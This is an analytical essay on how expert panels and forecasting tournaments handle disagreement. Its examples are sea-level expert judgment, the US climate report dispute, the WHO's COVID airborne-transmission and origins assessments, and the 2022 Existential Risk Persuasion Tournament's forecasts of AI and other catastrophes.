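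For *An expert judgement assessment of future sea level rise*, Bamber and Aspinall (2013) asked experts individually for estimates. They invited 26 ice-sheet specialists in 2010, and 14 answered. For each quantity, an expert gave a median and a range with a 90% chance of containing the truth. Bamber and Aspinall pooled the answers, giving more weight to experts who had done better on test questions with known answers. Experts scored well if their ranges contained the true values about as often as they should and were narrow enough to be informative. Bamber and Aspinall used only four test questions, fewer than they would have liked.

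The pooled median estimate was 29 centimetres of sea-level rise from the ice sheets alone by 2100, with a 90% range of 10 to 84. Adding the melting of smaller glaciers and the expansion of warmer seawater gave a total of 33 to 132 centimetres. The top of that range is more than twice the 59 centimetres in the IPCC's table.

Thirteen of the experts answered the same questions again in 2012 without looking at their earlier replies. Their pooled forecast of how fast the sea would be rising in 2100 hardly changed, though the upper end rose slightly. For West Antarctica, the upper limit rose from 10.5 to 16.9 millimetres a year, while the central estimate stayed about the same. The experts had not met to discuss their answers between the two surveys, so the repeat shows roughly how much opinion changes on its own in two years.

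Bamber and Aspinall asked experts whether the recent loss of ice was part of a long-term trend or a natural fluctuation, and the answers were nearly inconclusive. When all experts were counted equally, the average probability of a long-term trend was about 60% in both 2010 and 2012. With weights based on the test questions, it was 34% in 2010 and 50% in 2012. The two methods differed by about 26 points in 2010, which is more than the result of either method changed over the next two years of research.

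Pooled ranges can't show how far the experts disagree, because they mix two kinds of uncertainty. If every expert counts equally, then:

pooled variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of their central estimates

If two experts expect 20 and 40 centimetres, each with a standard deviation of 10, the pooled variance is 100 + 100 = 200, a standard deviation of about 14. Two experts who both expect 30 centimetres, each with a standard deviation of 14, produce almost the same pooled figure, though they agree completely.

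Hylke de Vries and Roderik van de Wal objected in 2015 that Bamber and Aspinall had barely discussed how strongly their experts diverged. When De Vries and Van de Wal reanalysed the same answers with a method that accounted for the lack of consensus, the high-end estimate for the ice sheets fell from 84 centimetres to 53. Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016) replied with their own tests of the proposed method. Neither side had new evidence about ice, so the choice of statistical method alone could raise a coastal planner's high-end estimate by more than half.

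Oppenheimer co-authored the next survey, *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (Bamber et al., 2019), which asked 22 experts how much the ice sheets would add to sea level under fixed amounts of warming. For 2 degrees, their pooled median was 26 centimetres by 2100, with a 5% chance of more than 81. For 5 degrees, it was 51 centimetres, with a 5% chance of more than 178. Under high emissions, the 90% range for total sea-level rise by 2100 extended above 2 metres. For 2200, the experts' pooled judgment was a 5% chance that the ice sheets alone would add more than 7.5 metres in the 5-degree case.

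The two surveys can't be compared exactly, because the experts in 2013 had made their own assumptions about warming, with a pooled forecast of about 3.5 degrees. Still, six years of intensive research hadn't brought the upper estimates down, partly because it had produced a new theory. In 2016 Robert DeConto and David Pollard modelled ice cliffs that collapse under their own weight once the floating ice in front of them has gone. *Assessing the Impact of Retreat Mechanisms* gives medians of 2 to 12 centimetres for Antarctica's contribution to sea-level rise by 2100 in four studies without this effect. The averages in DeConto and Pollard's two main cases were 64 and 105 centimetres. More research can justifiably widen the spread of expert opinion if it uncovers a danger that earlier estimates had ignored.

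Experts who can't agree on a number may still agree on where the uncertainty lies. Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Ice Sheet and Climate Processes Driving the Uncertainty in Projections*, traced most of the uncertainty in ice sheet projections for this century to surface melting in Greenland and to how firmly Antarctica's floating ice shelves hold back the ice on land.

By 2021 the IPCC had found a way to publish the contested number. It gave one set of projections for processes in which it had at least medium confidence. *Global mean sea level likely higher than present during the holocene* quotes one of these, a likely rise of 55 to 90 centimetres by 2100 under fairly high emissions. For very high emissions the IPCC added a separate case that included the disputed ice processes, drawing partly on the 2019 survey. Its upper figure was 1.61 metres, which the IPCC labelled low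 confidence. This answers much of the complaint from 2007. The engineer now has a figure to plan for, and the IPCC's authors could approve the same text without agreeing on how likely a collapse is.

### Rival reports and the American dispute

Climate scientists agree almost unanimously that human emissions are warming the planet, though they still argue about clouds and ice. That agreement is old. In 1979 the Charney committee, quoted by the historian of science Naomi Oreskes, saw "no reason to believe that these changes will be negligible". A few scientists disagree with the broader conclusion that the warming is a serious danger, and some have written their own assessments. From 2008 the Heartland Institute, an American free-market think tank, published reports that imitated the IPCC's, written by the Nongovernmental International Panel on Climate Change.

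In 2025 the US government produced a rival report. The Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, picked five scientists for a Climate Working Group soon after the White House dismissed more than 400 scientists working on the next National Climate Assessment, as the Los Angeles Times (2026) reported. In July the group published *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions on the U.S. Climate*, which questioned how severe global warming would be. The Environmental Protection Agency was then proposing to repeal its 2009 "endangerment finding", the legal basis for limiting greenhouse gases from vehicles. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, one of the proposal's arguments relied heavily on a draft of the group's report.

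Dessler and the climate scientist Robert Kopp organised a rebuttal by more than 85 researchers. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine carried out a fast-track review with their own money (Guillén, 2025, *National Academies launches 'fast-track' climate review ahead of EPA rulemaking*). Their 16-member committee reported in September 2025 that the evidence of harm from greenhouse gases was, in the National Academies' words, "beyond scientific dispute".

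Panel composition largely decided both results. Anyone who knew the published views of Wright's five scientists could have predicted their report, and the Academies' conclusion was also predictable. But the Academies' committee was more representative. The Academies choose members for their expertise and send their reports to outside reviewers, and their conclusion matched that of every IPCC report for decades. A report by five people chosen by a minister is weak evidence of a split among climate scientists, even though rival reports can be a sign that a field is dividing into camps. Neither process brought the two sides together to find out which facts they disagreed about, so neither could have narrowed the disagreement.

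The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires the US government's outside advisory committees to have a balanced membership and to work in the open. On 30 January 2026 a federal judge ruled that the Energy Department had acted unlawfully in forming the Climate Working Group, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Climate Working Group Violated Federal Law, Court Declares* (2026). The judge did not decide whether the group's science was right.

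Two weeks later, on 12 February, the EPA repealed the endangerment finding anyway. According to E&E News' *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback*, the agency said in a footnote to the final rule that it would not rely on the group's work because of concerns some commenters had raised. It now argued that the Clean Air Act gave it no authority to set emission standards in response to global climate change. *Trump EPA Dropped Controversial DOE Report From Endangerment Finding Repeal* (Pillion, 2026) quotes the agency as adding that, under this reading, it "cannot resolve remaining scientific controversies in this regulatory context".

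The EPA's change of argument helps separate the scientific dispute from the political one. The agency reached the result it had proposed without relying on its original scientific case, so closer agreement among scientists would probably not have stopped it. The remaining dispute is about what an agency may regulate and how much Americans should pay to avoid future harm, and people who accept the same estimate of climate sensitivity can disagree about both.

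Some critics think the IPCC's style of consensus makes scientific and political disputes harder to tell apart. Van der Sluijs and colleagues (2010) argued that this approach gives too little exposure to scientific and political dissent, and that climate science became politicised as a result. They wrote that it had hindered a full political debate in the Netherlands. When politicians present a policy as the direct consequence of agreed science, their opponents have an incentive to attack the science even if their real objection is to the policy. The EPA's first proposal fits that pattern, though an administration set on deregulation might well have attacked the science no matter how the IPCC had worded its reports.

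The repeal is now before a federal appeals court in Washington. By mid-August 2026 the court had not scheduled written arguments on the substance of the case, according to *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), a post on Watts Up With That?, a blog that opposes mainstream climate science. In September Earthjustice, an environmental law group challenging the repeal, reported in *Trump's EPA Rolled Back the 'Endangerment Finding.' We're Taking Them to Court* (2026) that the agency had turned to the emission standards for power plants.

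## Pandemic assessments from 2009 to 2025

The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, may have to advise governments within days of hearing about a new disease, whereas climate scientists have had decades to gather evidence on their disputes. The WHO relies on committees of outside experts to help. In June 2009 it declared a new strain of influenza a pandemic on the advice of one such committee. It did not name the members, apart from the chair, until August 2010 because it wanted to protect them from outside pressure, but the secrecy added to suspicions that vaccine makers had influenced them. A review committee found no evidence of this in 2011, though it criticised the secrecy. COVID-19 led to much larger disputes about how the virus spread, where it came from and what governments should do.

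### Whether the virus was airborne

*WHO clarifies terminology for air-transmitted pathogens* (Medical Xpress, 2024) recounts that in early 2020 the WHO and other experts said the COVID-19 virus spread in droplets from coughs and sneezes. Droplets were conventionally defined as particles more than about 5 micrometres wide, heavy enough to fall to the ground within a metre or two. Smaller particles, called aerosols, can float across a room and build up in stale air. People can avoid most droplets by keeping their distance, but they need open windows, air filters and close-fitting masks to protect themselves from aerosols.

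The WHO was at first confident enough to label airborne spread "misinformation", as Lazarus, Romero and colleagues (2022) point out in *A multinational Delphi consensus to end the COVID-19 public health threat*. In July 2020 the physicist Lidia Morawska and the environmental health scientist Donald Milton published an open letter, supported by 239 scientists, that urged health authorities to recognise airborne spread and recommend better ventilation. Within days the WHO conceded that it could not rule out airborne spread in crowded, badly ventilated rooms, but it didn't call this a main route of infection. The WHO took two years to say that COVID-19 is airborne, according to a *Nature* article that Lazarus and colleagues cite.

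Part of the disagreement was about terminology. In its summary of *Global technical consultation report on proposed terminology for pathogens*, the WHO acknowledges that disciplines have described spread through the air differently for decades. Hospital doctors associated "airborne" with measles and tuberculosis, which require respirators and specially ventilated rooms, while physicists used it to mean that infectious particles float. They could therefore disagree about whether to call a disease airborne even when they agreed about how the particles behaved.

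Two advisers could also agree on the probability and disagree about when to warn the public. Suppose both think there is a 40% chance that aerosols cause much of the spread. One would issue a warning at 10%, because opening windows is easy. The other wants to be 90% sure, because a false alarm would use up scarce respirators and damage trust in the agency. At 40%, only the first would sign a warning. Morawska and Milton's letter appealed to the precautionary principle, so some of its signatories' disagreement with the WHO was probably of this kind. Nobody can say how much without knowing the actual advisers' probabilities.

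By early 2022 there was little disagreement left about how the virus spread. In the Delphi study that Lazarus and colleagues ran between February and April of that year, 92% of panellists agreed that the virus was airborne and riskiest in poorly ventilated indoor spaces, and another 8% somewhat agreed. Morawska and several other aerosol scientists sat on the panel, so the figures may overstate agreement elsewhere. But the panellists came from 112 countries and territories, and most worked in public health, clinical medicine or health policy.

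The WHO consulted on terminology in stages from 2021 to 2023, according to RTTNews' *WHO Defines Uniform Terminology For Air-transmitted Pathogens*, and published the results in April 2024. The WHO and four major public health agencies agreed to stop dividing particles into droplets and aerosols. Their replacement term, "infectious respiratory particles", covers a continuous range of sizes, as the trade publication Respiratory Therapy explained. WHO (2024) accurately described the outcome as "shared agreement on terminology", because people can adopt the new term without agreeing on how much infection travels by each route.

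The WHO's advisory process seems to have delayed agreement on a text and done little to bring experts' beliefs closer together. Experts were mostly persuaded by arguments made in journals and in public, and the consultation clarified the terminology after opinion had largely shifted. Critics blamed the choice of panel members, because the WHO's advisers on infection control came largely from hospital medicine, and the people who study how particles move through air had to argue their case from outside. In the WHO's defence, an agency that revised its advice after every new study would also make mistakes. But the WHO began by telling the public that the other side was wrong, when it could have said that experts disagreed.

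### Where the virus came from

In May 2020 the WHO's member states asked it to help find the source of the virus. A team of international and Chinese experts worked together in Wuhan in January and February 2021 and reported in March. They rated four routes on a verbal scale:

| Route | The joint team's rating, 2021 |
|---|---|
| From bats through another animal | Likely to very likely |
| Directly from bats to people | Possible to likely |
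| Through frozen food | Possible |
| Laboratory incident | Extremely unlikely |

The team proposed no further study of the laboratory theory, as ABS-CBN News noted. Peter Ben Embarek, who led the international side, later said in a Danish documentary that the Chinese scientists had not wanted to mention the theory, and agreed to include it on condition that the report recommended no specific studies of it. If so, the lack of a recommendation was negotiated, and readers can't infer from it what the members thought should happen next. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the WHO's Director-General, distanced the agency from the rating on the day the report came out, saying that the team had not examined the laboratory theory extensively enough and that all hypotheses remained open.

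Tedros then set up a standing panel of 27 experts, the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO). Its first report, in June 2022, called for further investigation of a possible laboratory incident. SAGO had agreed on this "apart from three objections", according to the Washington Examiner's *WHO report sparks renewed clash with China over COVID-19 origins*. Health Policy Watch reported that a footnote named the objectors as Yungui Yang of China, Vladimir Dedkov of Russia and Carlos Morel of Brazil.

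In fifteen months, the WHO's experts went from proposing no further study of the laboratory theory to asking for it. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms control, observed that SAGO had no new data on the theory, so new evidence doesn't explain the change. But the rules had changed. The joint study had needed a text that its Chinese members would accept, while SAGO could publish what most members wanted and record the objections in a footnote.

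SAGO met 52 times before publishing its second report, WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2*, on 27 June 2025. It concluded that the weight of the available evidence suggested that the virus had spread to people from animals, but that it could neither prove nor rule out a laboratory accident. It found no support for the frozen food theory. It judged that natural evolution could readily explain the features that had raised suspicions of deliberate manipulation, though biological data did not refute manipulation.

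The press correctly reported that a SAGO member resigned and that names are missing from the 2025 report. Morel resigned on 13 June 2025, two weeks before publication, and asked not to be listed as an author. Yang, Dedkov and Sowath Ly of Cambodia also asked not to be listed but did not resign. The other 23 members signed. The 2025 author list therefore omits all three members who objected in 2022, as well as Ly, who had not. SAGO's chair, the virologist Marietjie Venter, said the group had not reached a consensus, according to ASCP's *WHO Expert Group Unable To Determine Consensus Answer On COVID-19’s Origin* (2025).

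Four members, about 15% of the group, would not put their names to the text, and the footnote that lists them gives no reasons. A member might withdraw because of a scientific objection, government pressure or a dislike of the wording. The 23 signatures also do not show how likely each signatory thought a laboratory accident was, since the wording allowed very different estimates.

### What missing data does to a dispute

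Discussion can spread information among a panel's members, but it can't supply information that none of them has. Without that information, the panel may be unable to interpret the evidence it does have. The 2021 team learned of 174 people in Wuhan who fell ill in December 2019. Of those whose histories were known, about 33% had a link to the Huanan Seafood Market, 23% had a link to another market and 45% had no link to any market. Many of the people without a link to Huanan lived near it. This points towards the market, unless doctors were more likely to find cases there. Under an early definition, pneumonia patients with a link to Huanan could count as suspected cases without first taking antibiotics for three days and failing to improve, which would have made cases connected to the market easier to count.

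SAGO found the most compelling evidence for an animal source in swabs from the market's stalls. Some stalls had traces of both the virus and animals that can catch it, but people infected at the market could also have left the virus there. Many of the animals had probably gone before anyone could test them, because officials closed and disinfected the market on 1 January 2020. Tests of stored blood from more than 32,000 Wuhan donors found no infections before December 2019. This makes it unlikely that the virus was spreading widely before then, but doesn't show how the first person caught it.

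Some of the missing evidence may still exist. The WHO had asked China for hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, more details of the animals on sale in Wuhan, and information about work and safety conditions in the city's laboratories. China had provided none of these (WHO, 2025). SAGO also wanted information from Germany and the United States, including the data behind government reports. Other evidence is probably permanently lost. In August 2021, scientists connected to the WHO warned that the window for collecting data was "closing fast", according to the Associated Press report *WHO: COVID origins unclear but lab leak theory needs study* (2022).

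Missing data can even create disagreement where none existed, because people interpret the refusal to share it differently. In a hypothetical case, two people each give a 25% probability to a laboratory accident, then learn that a government has withheld laboratory records. The first thinks the government would withhold them 90% of the time if there had been an accident and 85% of the time if there had not, because it is secretive anyway. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.06, so this person's estimate rises to 26%. The second agrees on the 90% but thinks an innocent government would withhold the records only 30% of the time. That gives a ratio of 3, and this person's estimate rises to 50%. Neither has made a mistake in reasoning. They are now 24 points apart because they disagree about how governments behave. Epidemiologists have no special knowledge of that, so adding more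 of them to the panel wouldn't help much.

American intelligence agencies, which also had secret sources, disagreed too. The WHO report summarises their published assessments. In 2021 four agencies and the National Intelligence Council favoured natural exposure to an infected animal, with low confidence. One agency favoured a laboratory incident, with moderate confidence, and three could not choose between the two explanations. The council attributed the disagreement largely to gaps in the evidence and to differences in how the agencies had studied intelligence reports and scientific papers.

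By 2023 the FBI and the Department of Energy both favoured a laboratory incident, for different reasons, while the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and one other agency remained undecided. In January 2025 the CIA also favoured a laboratory origin, with low confidence. Fewer agencies were therefore undecided than in 2021, and the rest were more evenly split. This is a mild form of hardening, since most of the agencies have little confidence in their answers.

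Readers of SAGO's second report have divided in a similar way, and both readings are defensible because the report called animals the best supported source but left the question open. Holmes, Rambaut and colleagues (2025), four scientists who had long argued for a natural origin, emphasised the finding about animals in *COVID conspiracy theories are making it harder to prevent the next pandemic*. A critic quoted in Global Issues' *Four Years Later, Still No Clarity* (2025) complained that the report "adds almost nothing" to the work of independent investigators.

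SAGO's most useful product may be its list of missing evidence. Laboratory staff health records from late 2019, or the results of tests on animals at the farms that supplied the market, could change minds on either side, but nobody has been able to check them. SAGO's members could not agree even on the list, because the three who objected in 2022 opposed further studies of the laboratory theory.

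### What governments should do

In October 2020, scientists who disagreed about pandemic policy formed opposing camps without any formal assessment. Three professors from Harvard, Oxford and Stanford wrote the Great Barrington Declaration, which proposed "focused protection", meaning shielding the people most at risk while everyone else resumed normal life and built up immunity through infection. Within two weeks, other researchers published the John Snow Memorandum in *The Lancet*, which called this a dangerous fallacy and urged governments to suppress the virus. Thousands of scientists and doctors signed one or the other. Signatories did not have to answer the other side's arguments or make a forecast that could turn out wrong, and changing their minds later meant contradicting themselves in public.

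Lazarus and colleagues took a more orderly approach in their 2022 Delphi study. Four co-chairs chose a core group of 40 experts, 29 of whom they knew well, and the core group suggested others from their own networks. The organisers also searched the research literature for authors in countries with few or no invitees. They invited 696 people, and 386 completed the first round. Panellists rated draft statements about the pandemic in rounds one and two, draft recommendations in round two, and the final versions of both in round three. Items passed if at least 67% of those who felt qualified to answer chose "agree" or "somewhat agree".

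| Average agreement | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements | 89% | 90% | 96% |
| Recommendations | not yet drafted | 93% | 98% |

All 41 statements and 57 recommendations passed. Lazarus and colleagues say that the rise in agreement strengthens their confidence in the process. But they rewrote the items between rounds in response to thousands of comments, so a panellist who disagreed in February and agreed in April may have preferred the new wording without changing their mind. Readers can't tell from the published averages how much of the rise came from changes in belief and how much from changes in wording. Dalkey's students at RAND, by contrast, had answered the same question about telephones twice.

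Dropouts probably contributed less to the rise. About 70 of the 386 panellists did not answer the final questions on the statements. In round one, about 42 people would have disagreed with an average statement. Dropouts alone could have raised agreement from 89% to 96% only if about 30 of those 42 were among the 70 who left, which is possible but unlikely. In any case, the panel had little disagreement to remove, since it started at 89% agreement.

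The remaining disagreement was mostly about values and the use of state power. Opposition was highest, at 18%, to considering economic incentives to increase vaccination, and 16% disagreed that people able to make medical decisions have the right to make their own about vaccination. As in the American climate dispute, better evidence might not settle such questions.

### Who chose the panel

Kepp, Aavitsland and colleagues (2024), including the Stanford epidemiologist John Ioannidis, argued in *Panel stacking is a threat to consensus statement validity* that the organisers had filled the panel with people who already shared a view. They checked names against 11 open letters, articles and membership lists and found that 14 of the 40 core members, and 73 of the 367 panellists who had agreed to be named, had publicly supported "Zero-COVID", the policy of eliminating the virus instead of living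 with it. Only 2 of the 73 had disclosed this support in the study, though *Nature*, which published it, asks authors to declare unpaid membership of advocacy groups.

Kepp and colleagues compare the 35% share in the core group with their guess that key members of such groups made up less than 1% of scientists who published on COVID-19. This exaggerates the problem, because most of those scientists never worked on pandemic policy, and people who do are more likely to have joined a campaign. It would be fairer to compare the core group with other experts on pandemic policy, but Kepp and colleagues don't do this.

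The advocates' votes can't have decided the results either. Even if all 73 agreed with everything, average agreement among the other four-fifths of the panel would be about 95% on the statements, compared with 96% for the full panel, and about 97.5% on the recommendations, compared with 98%.

But the core group's members also had influence through proposing panellists, drafting the items and deciding how to respond to comments. If they tended to invite people who thought as they did, removing the known campaigners would leave their like-minded acquaintances in place. Kepp and colleagues found that 41 panellists had signed a letter in favour of "vaccines-plus", which combines vaccination with measures such as masks and ventilation. The panel ranked this approach third among its 57 recommendations. There may be good reasons for the policy, but the ranking is weak evidence of what a differently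 chosen panel would have recommended.

A core group can also keep a dispute out of the results by not asking about it. The critics searched the statements and recommendations for "lockdown", "learning loss", "cost-benefit" and "tradeoff", and found none of these terms. They also found that none of the panellists ranked among the most cited scientists in any field of economics or social science. An economist who thought school closures had done more harm than good would have found few items directly about that question.

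Searching for missing words is a crude test, however. One recommendation was that governments should consider broad restrictions on civil liberties only if a severe, fast-spreading variant appeared while immunity was waning or vaccines were failing. This covers lockdowns without using the word, and 92% of the panel agreed with it. The condition suggests that the panel was not trying to eliminate the virus regardless of the consequences.

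Lazarus and colleagues had anticipated some of this criticism. They named the difficulty of building a truly representative panel as a main concern about the method, but argued that their mixed approach to recruitment had reduced the bias. The literature search did bring in people from outside the organisers' networks, but it corrected for geography and not for opinion. Lazarus and colleagues also acknowledged that they had not done a formal systematic review of the evidence, because there were too many studies and new ones kept appearing. Kepp and colleagues reply that such a review is the best protection against a one-sided panel, because members then have to reconcile their judgments with the same evidence.

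Both the critics and the Delphi panel included people who had already taken public positions. *Panel stacking is a threat to consensus statement validity* declares that one of its co-authors, the chemist Michael Levitt, signed the Great Barrington Declaration. Trisha Greenhalgh, who sat on the panel, had co-written the John Snow Memorandum. These are only two people, and many on both sides had signed neither document. But by 2022 many of the best-informed people had taken a public position, which makes it hard to settle the argument over panel composition by appealing to neutral experts. The same argument arises for Delphi studies of AI risk. A more practical test would be to let the critics recruit a second panel and add their own items, then put the combined list to both panels. If the two panels gave similar answers, selection would matter less than Kepp and colleagues fear. If they didn't,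 the items on which they differed most would show what the two sides actually disagree about.

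## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 2022

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experts and superforecasters answered the same questions and were paid to argue with each other. According to a summary Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute, 169 people took part between June and October 2022. Of these, 89 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or other dangers to humanity. The other 80 were superforecasters, generalists with a record of very accurate forecasts over periods of up to about two years. The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

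The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose earlier research had identified the superforecasters, planned the tournament with Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. Rodriguez and Harris (2024) interviewed Karger about it in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The best-known estimates of extinction risk at the time came from one philosopher, Toby Ord, and Karger could find no systematic survey of a large group. Earlier writers had used "AI risk" for anything from annoyance to human extinction, so the organisers spent about six months writing definitions. They defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and they counted any fall in the population to below 5,000 as extinction.

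### Four stages

In the first stage, participants made their forecasts independently. In the second, they joined teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, and could revise their forecasts after discussion. The expert teams mixed specialists from every field, so AI researchers debated AI risk with people who studied nuclear weapons or pathogens before they met any superforecasters. In the third stage, the organisers merged the teams so that experts and superforecasters could argue directly. In the fourth, participants saw the other teams' forecasts and could update their own once more. Participants wrote more than five million words of explanation during the tournament.

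Everyone had to answer the questions about catastrophe and extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100. They also answered a random selection of 45 shorter-run questions, on topics such as spending on the largest AI training run. To reward persuasion, the organisers gave cash prizes to the participants whose comments and explanations were voted most useful by their teammates. The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asked for explanations that would change other people's views in the right direction. Teammates could judge whether an argument had changed their views, but for a question about 2100 they couldn't know whether the change was in the right direction.

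The organisers set aside money to pay people for forecasts up to 2030 according to a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters maximise their expected reward by stating what they believe. One such rule sets a penalty equal to the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes an event has a 30% chance and says so has an expected penalty of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. Saying 10% would raise it to 0.3 × 0.9² + 0.7 × 0.1² = 0.25.

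### Paying for forecasts about 2100

Paying forecasters for accuracy doesn't work for distant events, since few people will try harder today for a payment in 2100. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had already warned that ordinary tournaments were badly suited to extinction because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. It proposed reciprocal scoring, which pays people for predicting what other forecasters will say.

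Participants in the tournament gave three answers to each long-run question: their own belief, which earned nothing, and their predictions of what the superforecasters and the experts would say. Suppose one participant puts the chance of extinction caused by AI at 10%, but predicts medians of 1% for the superforecasters and 5% for the experts. A second participant predicts 0.5% and 4%. The medians turn out to be 0.38% and 3%, so the second participant earns more for being closer on both, even if that person privately believes the risk is 40%.

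Reciprocal scoring can encourage accuracy if the people whose answers you are predicting are careful and well informed, because the best way to predict their answers is then to study the evidence yourself. Karger pointed out that if they were random passers-by, you might do best to say 50%, because they would probably say that about a hard question.

Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,500 members of the public, using short-run questions whose answers they could later check. One group of 500 had no incentive to be accurate, a second earned money for accuracy, and a third earned money for predicting superforecasters' answers. The second and third groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the first. But superforecasters have a record of accuracy on short-run questions, so the experiment can't show whether predicting their opinions about 2100 makes forecasts more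 accurate.

Participants who predicted others' answers well also tended to give lower estimates of risk. Among the AI experts, the best-scoring fifth put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 3%, while the median for all AI experts was 12%. Better forecasters might be less worried, but other explanations are possible. The superforecasters scored higher than the experts only because they were better at predicting one another, which is easier in a small community whose members often discuss forecasts. People with unusual views will also predict the median badly if they assume that others partly share those views, whether or not the views are right.

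### How far apart the groups stood

The table gives the final median forecasts for 2100, using participants' own beliefs rather than their predictions of others' answers. The experts in the AI and nuclear rows are specialists in those subjects, and the rows for all causes include every expert.

| By 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% | 9.9 | 1.8 |
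| AI extinction | 3% | 0.38% | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| Nuclear extinction | 0.55% | 0.074% | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 11 | 0.9 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 5 | 1.8 |

Some accounts round the superforecasters' figure for AI catastrophe to 2%. At one point in the interview, Karger gave the medians for AI extinction as 6% and 1%, but those match the figures for extinction from any cause.

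The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* described the two groups as furthest apart on AI, in percentage points, and closest on nuclear war. For extinction, however, the size of the difference depends heavily on the unit. The AI gap was five times as wide as the nuclear gap in percentage points, which should matter to someone deciding where to spend money. But the AI experts' estimate was 7.9 times the superforecasters', and the nuclear experts' estimate was 7.4 times the superforecasters'. In log-odds, the superforecasters were almost as far from the nuclear experts as from the AI experts, so the dispute wasn't only about AI.

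The superforecasters put the chance of a biological catastrophe by 2100 at 1.8%, a little below their figure for AI. The institute's ranking implies that the gap on biological risk fell between those on AI and nuclear war. But the organisers asked some pathogen questions only once, in a survey after the tournament, because the institute's funders worried that they might spread dangerous information, so it is impossible to tell whether opinions on those questions were converging.

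Experts and superforecasters gave virtually identical estimates, about 0.004%, of the chance of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids. Forecasters can base these estimates on records of past impacts, as Karger noted, while the dangers from AI and nuclear war have no comparable history. The agreement also counts against the idea that experts give higher numbers to any small risk.

### What moved

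The clearest movement was in forecasts of AI extinction by 2100.

| AI extinction by 2100 | First stage | Final |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.38% |
| Gap in points | 5.5 | 2.6 |
| Gap in log-odds | 2.5 | 2.1 |

The gap between the experts and the superforecasters halved in percentage points but shrank by less than a fifth in log-odds. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the experts' estimate was about ten times the superforecasters' before and after. The more exact ratios were 12 before and 8 after.

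Both the experts and the superforecasters became less worried. The experts' drop alone would have narrowed the gap between the groups, but the superforecasters' drop undid almost two-fifths of that narrowing, measured in log-odds. Persuasion may still have changed some experts' minds, but if the superforecasters learned anything from the AI specialists, it didn't make them more worried as a group.

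Forecasts for 2050 and for extinction from any cause also converged somewhat. Too few people gave both early and late forecasts on the short-run questions for the organisers to measure convergence. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) summed up the whole exercise as "minimal convergence". That fairly describes the log-odds, but the gap halved in percentage points, which could reasonably be called substantial.

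The two groups agreed more about how AI would develop than about how dangerous it would be. The experts expected an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, by 2046, and the superforecasters expected one by 2060. The experts expected AI to have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2038, and the superforecasters by 2050. They disagreed much more about the economic effects. AI experts gave a 25% chance that annual world economic growth would exceed 15% at some point before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. In their written explanations, the less worried participants often argued that regulation would slow dangerous uses of AI, or that AI would have little reason to hunt down people in remote places.

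In the survey after the tournament, respondents estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 on the assumption that artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or transform society as profoundly, would arrive by 2070. Under this assumption, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The gap almost tripled in percentage points but shrank only from 2.2 to 1.8 in log-odds. The comparison is rough because only about 20 AI experts answered and the survey didn't define extinction in detail. Still, the two groups would probably have kept most of their disagreement even if they had agreed that such AI was coming.

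The two groups agreed more readily on priorities. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the dangers, both groups gave the largest share to AI. Karger suggested that the two sides might agree on many policies even while their estimates of the risk stayed ten times apart.

### Explanations for the deadlock

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported the results in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, published in the *International Journal of Forecasting*. They wrote that the lack of movement would be puzzling if the participants were Bayesians sifting methodically through clues about the distant future. It would be less puzzling if the participants had limited rationality and looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, and did so more freely when they were less likely to face embarrassing feedback.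 Forecasters may have to admit they were wrong about next year, but few of the participants will ever learn whether they were right about 2100.

Karger and colleagues offered two findings in support. The participants most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They also overestimated how worried other people were about the long run, which could happen if they had paid more attention to people who agreed with them.

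Both findings fit this explanation, but they also fit others. People who expect AI progress to accelerate and people who expect it to level off can make the same forecast for next year and very different ones for 2100, without bias on either side. Karger similarly noted in the interview that a flat line and the start of an exponential curve are hard to tell apart. People can also reasonably treat their own opinion as some evidence of what other informed people think, and those with high estimates who do so will tend to overestimate other people's. Both findings concern the most worried participants, so we can't infer much from them about whether the superforecasters also looked for confirming evidence.

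Different priors may help explain the deadlock. Bayesians who start with different priors but give each argument the same weight will shift by the same amount in log-odds, so the gap between them stays the same. The tournament partly fits that pattern, since both groups lowered their estimates, though the experts lowered theirs more. The groups also disagreed about risks other than AI, and people who gave high estimates for one danger tended to give high estimates for the others. This may reflect a general belief about how fragile the world is, and arguments specific to AI wouldn't necessarily change that belief.

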